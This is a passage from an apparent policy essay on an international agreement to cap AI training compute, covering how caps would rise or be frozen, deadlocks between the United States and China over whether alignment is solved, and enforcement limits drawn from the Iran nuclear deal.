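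If the vote fails, the cap rises to four times its old level in year eight and 16 times in year nine. An alarming incident at one of these steps might persuade enough governments to change their minds, but the first such incident might be too severe to recover from.

A freeze may also weaken over time. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a fixed cap would after eight years allow the equivalent of 256 times as much training. The reviewer would therefore need the power to lower the cap as well as raise it.

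### Disputed

Suppose the United States says that alignment is solved, China says that it isn't, and the reviewer's experts are split. Until year eight, deadlock keeps the cap where it is, so China can gain by prolonging the argument. After that, deadlock raises the cap, so the United States can gain by prolonging it. Each government has reason to negotiate before the default turns against it, but they may disagree about which of them needs to hurry, since each might expect to win the vote on a freeze.

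The tribunal could quickly rule on whether a freeze was valid, but it couldn't make a government accept the ruling, just as France couldn't make Russia accept that the sanctions on Iran were back. The inspectors' budget and appointments should continue unless governments vote to end them, so that such a dispute doesn't stop inspections.

No combination of dates and conditions would keep a great power in the agreement. The United States, for example, withdrew from the Iran deal while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Combining dates and conditions also would not remove a mandate holder that controlled the monitoring systems and refused to hand them over in year eight.

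Restoring the halt after a mistake would also be much harder than restoring sanctions, and even restoring sanctions on Iran did not get inspectors back in. They have been unable to verify the state of Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, the Associated Press reports. Governments could lower the cap on training again, but that would not recover a dangerous model that somebody had already trained and copied.
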